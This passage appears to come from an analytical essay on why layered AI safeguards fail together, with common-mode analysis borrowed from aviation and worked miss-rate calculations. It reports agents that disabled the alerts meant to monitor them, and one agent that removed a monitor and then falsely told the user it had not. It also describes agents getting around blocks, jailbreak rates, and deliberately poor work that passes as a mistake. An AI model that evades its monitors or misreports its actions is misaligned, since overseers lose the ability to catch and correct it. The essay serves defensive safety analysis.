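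The entries are the researchers' judgements, which they call highly exploratory and uncertain. Some contradict their own text. For example, they write that iterated amplification may be vulnerable to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as safe from both. We also can't infer from a shared weakness how often two methods would fail together, since each might fail in only a small and different fraction of the cases where the condition holds. And the analysis leaves out monitors and other safeguards around the model, which make up most of OpenAI's layers. The analysis is more useful as a list of possible shared causes than as an estimate of risk.

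### What a rare shared condition does to three layers

Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed design for AI safeguards, gives a bound on how often a stack of detectors can miss. Suppose a shared condition is present in a fraction γ of harmful cases and may defeat every layer. In all other cases the layers miss independently, at rates ε1, ε2 and so on. Then

P(all layers miss) ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε1 × ε2 × …

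This is very close to the beta-factor model, except that γ is a fraction of all harmful cases, not of one layer's misses.

Take three layers that each miss 5% of cases when the shared condition is absent. If they were fully independent, all three would miss 0.05³, or 0.0125%, of cases. Now let a shared condition that defeats all three be present 1% of the time. The joint miss rate is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05³ = 1.012%

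Of 10,000 harmful requests, about 101 get through instead of one. The shared condition might be a language that all three layers handle badly, or a technical field missing from all their training data.

Each layer now misses 5.95% of cases overall. A developer who measured the layers separately would hardly notice the extra percentage point, but it accounts for about 99% of the joint misses. About 17% of each layer's misses come from the shared condition, equivalent to a beta factor of 0.17. That is higher than the beta factor for most of the nuclear components described earlier, but lower than the one for the cooling-water screens.

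| Change to the stack | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.012% |
| Add a fourth layer with the same weakness | 1.001% |
| Cut each layer's independent miss rate from 5% to 1% | 1.000% |
| Halve how often the shared condition occurs | 0.512% |

The bound is pessimistic if the shared condition only weakens the layers. If each layer had a 50% chance of missing whenever the condition was present, independently of the others, the joint miss rate would be about 0.14%, which is still 11 times the product rule's figure.

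To guarantee a joint miss rate below a target from these assumptions alone, a developer has to show that the shared condition is rarer than the target. Eslamimehr uses this result to argue for layers from different vendors, with different training data and separate policies. Developers would have to estimate the formula's γ from attacks staged by testers and from exercises in which conditions change.

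### Common-mode questions for AI safeguards

AI developers could check each pair of layers against a list of shared causes, as aircraft engineers do in common-mode analysis. Eslamimehr names base models, training data, policies and infrastructure as things that make layers fail together, and the aircraft and software cases suggest several more.

| Question about the layers | How one cause could defeat them all |
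|---|---|
| Do they use the same base model? | They misread the same unusual wording or technical detail |
| Did they learn from the same data? | None of them has seen examples of a new kind of misuse |
| Do they enforce the same written policy? | The policy permits something dangerous |
| Did one model label their training examples? | They all learn the labelling model's mistakes |
| Did developers test them on the same cases? | A gap in the tests hides the same weakness in each |
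| Do they share a team or infrastructure? | One wrong assumption or faulty update affects them all |
| Can the AI system reach its own monitor? | The misbehaviour disables the check that should catch it |

A "yes" should lead to a requirement, but as with aircraft, it doesn't rule out the design. For instance, if one model labelled the examples for both the refusal training and the classifiers, the developer could have experts relabel a sample and look for mistakes that both layers learned.

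Separate training, as in OpenAI's biology safeguards, addresses only some of the listed shared causes. Two layers trained separately could still learn from the same threat scenarios. The classifiers that read Astra's internal activity also depend on the model they monitor. If that activity doesn't differ between a disguised request and a harmless one, the model will probably comply, and the classifier will have no signal to detect. The second tier of the misuse monitor is a separate model, which should help in such cases, but it receives only what the first tier passes on.

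A bad policy shared by several layers is particularly hard to detect from inside the company, because layers that follow it correctly will pass the company's tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested the safeguarded version of Astra on requests it thought the system should refuse. OpenAI reports that the system refused 82.9% of them. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the model alone responded safely to 99.8% of severe requests and 97.0% of requests with both legitimate and harmful uses. The tests differ in several ways, so the gap proves nothing about the policy. But if OpenAI's policy permits some of the requests that SecureBio would refuse, another layer enforcing the same policy wouldn't stop them.

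OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident that year with a model designed to work on its own for long periods. After the company gave some staff access, the model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment hadn't captured, and OpenAI paused access. It then rebuilt the safety system around several layers and monitoring of whole tasks, and used the observed failures to write new tests. As with the L-1011's oil seals, failures in use revealed a shared gap, but this time the developer paused use to look for it.

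Infrastructure can also remove a layer entirely. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the misalignment monitor doesn't cover requests sent through one of its interfaces. For some requests sent through another interface, the monitor can send an alert but can't automatically stop the conversation. Other safety checks still apply, and OpenAI advises customers to keep their own safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions. An analyst who applied the monitor's average miss rate to every request would be wrong about the requests it doesn't cover.

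### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which AI agents had weakened the monitoring meant to catch their misbehaviour. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an agent working on a repair switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team on 3 October. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the workplace chat history, and it treated that instruction as a reason to suppress the alerts.

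On 6 October, OpenAI discovered that another agent had removed the monitor from a program it was moving, so that the code would match a reference version. The agent then told the user it had not removed the monitor. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-6.1 Sol in the first case and GPT-6 Astra in the second. OpenAI had also seen several other cases where agents launched software with monitoring switched off.

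ABC News reports that both agents had considered whether to preserve the monitoring, but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. OpenAI thinks the cause could be "benign" over-persistence in finishing the task, but says it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation.

The explanation matters for fixing the models, but the monitor is equally useless whether the agent meant to escape it or was only careless. Suppose an agent seriously misbehaves in one task in 1,000 and a working monitor misses 5% of those cases. Multiplying gives 5 undetected cases in 100,000 tasks. If the agent also disables the monitor in a fifth of the cases where it misbehaves, the result is

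0.001 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.00024

or 24 in 100,000. This is a cascade, as when one pump's failure overloads the other. Building the monitor from another company's model wouldn't help, because the agent could switch that off just as easily. Developers would do better to deny agents the permissions they need to alter monitoring, and to have a separate system raise an alarm when a monitor stops reporting. Without that alarm, a disabled monitor is a latent failure, like the jammed backup valve.

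Before the release, OpenAI had tested a similar problem by looking at what an agent did after a second model blocked its action. The results were encouraging. OpenAI found that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and that Astra never did. But the test didn't cover the situation in the October incident, where the monitor hadn't blocked anything and was part of the code the agent was changing. Boeing's simulator tests had a similar limitation because they left out the cockpit warnings. OpenAI had cautioned that a test without failures doesn't establish that a model will respect every restriction.

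An agent can also affect its monitor without switching it off. OpenAI's misalignment monitor reads the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, so part of the monitor's evidence comes from the system it is checking. OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information than its predecessor's. The monitor also reads the agent's actions, and OpenAI's tests suggest that these alone would reveal many highly destructive acts. Actions are much less helpful for catching a model that deliberately does poor work, which can look like an honest mistake.

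### Where the comparison with aircraft breaks down

People who want to misuse a model will look for requests that pass every layer, whereas ice forms regardless of which aircraft's sensors are most likely to freeze. The frequency of a shared condition in ordinary traffic may therefore be a poor guide to the risk. In the three-layer example, someone who tried 100 different requests, each with the same 1.012% chance of getting through, would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If the layers were independent, the chance would be 1.2%. A real attacker could do better than chance by learning from each refusal, and could tell others what worked.

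To prepare for a determined attacker, AI developers could assume the shared condition is present, as the FAA has applicants do with ordinary icing, and test how the layers perform under it. The chance of a miss still matters for accidental harm and for attackers who get few attempts because the developer bans their accounts.

Models also change much faster than aircraft. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional safety arguments rely on stable designs and known ways of failing. Developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may not control when that model changes.

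What a safeguard is meant to block can change between versions. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1's safeguards to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, except for some work on finding software vulnerabilities. OpenAI has to train its activity-based classifiers separately for each model. A measured correlation between two layers may therefore be out of date within months, and developers can't build up the decades of experience with similar designs that Downer credits for airline safety. But they can repair a shared weakness much faster than an airline can replace the sensors on a whole fleet.

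The third difference is the size of the failure rates. On a set of jailbreak attempts, OpenAI found that Astra alone failed to refuse 8.5% of cybersecurity requests and 2.7% of high-risk biology requests, whereas a typical redundant aircraft component fails about once in 100,000 hours. OpenAI chose these prompts to be hard, so Astra's failure rates don't describe ordinary use, but no aircraft maker would count on a channel that failed so often under foreseeable conditions.

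High failure rates at least make joint failures easy to count. Suppose a model fails to refuse 500 of 10,000 harmful test requests. The developer can run the monitor on those 500 answers and count the misses. If the monitor misses 5% of harmful content overall, it should miss about 25 of them if the two safeguards fail independently, and a count of 100 would be clear evidence of a shared cause. The result would apply only to the kinds of request tested, so the developer would have to repeat the test with new attacks and after every major change.

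### Reasons to layer anyway

Correlation reduces the benefit of extra layers but rarely removes it. In the three-layer example, the stack lets through 1.012% of harmful requests, compared with 5.95% for any one layer. That is nearly a sixfold improvement, though far smaller than the product rule predicts. Eslamimehr notes that if every layer has to miss for the system to fail, the joint miss rate can't exceed that of the best layer, whatever the correlation. That guarantee doesn't hold if developers relax one layer because they trust another, as the rules for aircraft software allow when two items are independent.

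Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's models hacked another company, Hugging Face. Based on tests done afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards then in use on its public products would have prevented the attack. This is a developer's judgement about one incident, but it is a good reason not to run a capable model without the outer layers, even in a test.

Some layers also work so differently that they are unlikely to share many weaknesses. Trusted access depends on who the user is, so a cleverly worded prompt doesn't defeat it, although a stolen account might. Account enforcement can act on a pattern of requests that each look harmless. These differences resemble the functional independence of wheel brakes and thrust reversers.

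OpenAI also expects that an attacker pursuing biological misuse would need repeated help with many steps, so a single answer that slips past one layer is less worrying. This is reasonable if each step requires a new way around the safeguards, but that is another independence assumption. A universal jailbreak, which works on many different requests, could get the attacker through all the steps. OpenAI treats these jailbreaks as a particularly important threat and concentrates some of its testing on them.

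Adding layers also blocks more legitimate requests. If any layer can block a request and three layers each wrongly block 1% of legitimate ones, together they could block up to 3%. SecureBio found that Astra's safeguards allowed 95.3% of harmless biology requests, compared with 99% for the previous model, although they also stopped more harmful ones. Each extra layer therefore has to catch enough harmful requests that the others miss to justify the legitimate ones it blocks.

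A weaker layer can therefore be the better choice. Suppose the first layer misses 5% of harmful requests. If a second layer also misses 5% overall, but misses half of the requests that the first one missed, 2.5% of harmful requests get past both. If the second layer instead misses 20%, independently of the first, only 1% get past both. Dung and Mai apply the same reasoning to research funding, arguing that a technique with unusual weaknesses can add more to a stack than a more reliable one that fails when the others do.
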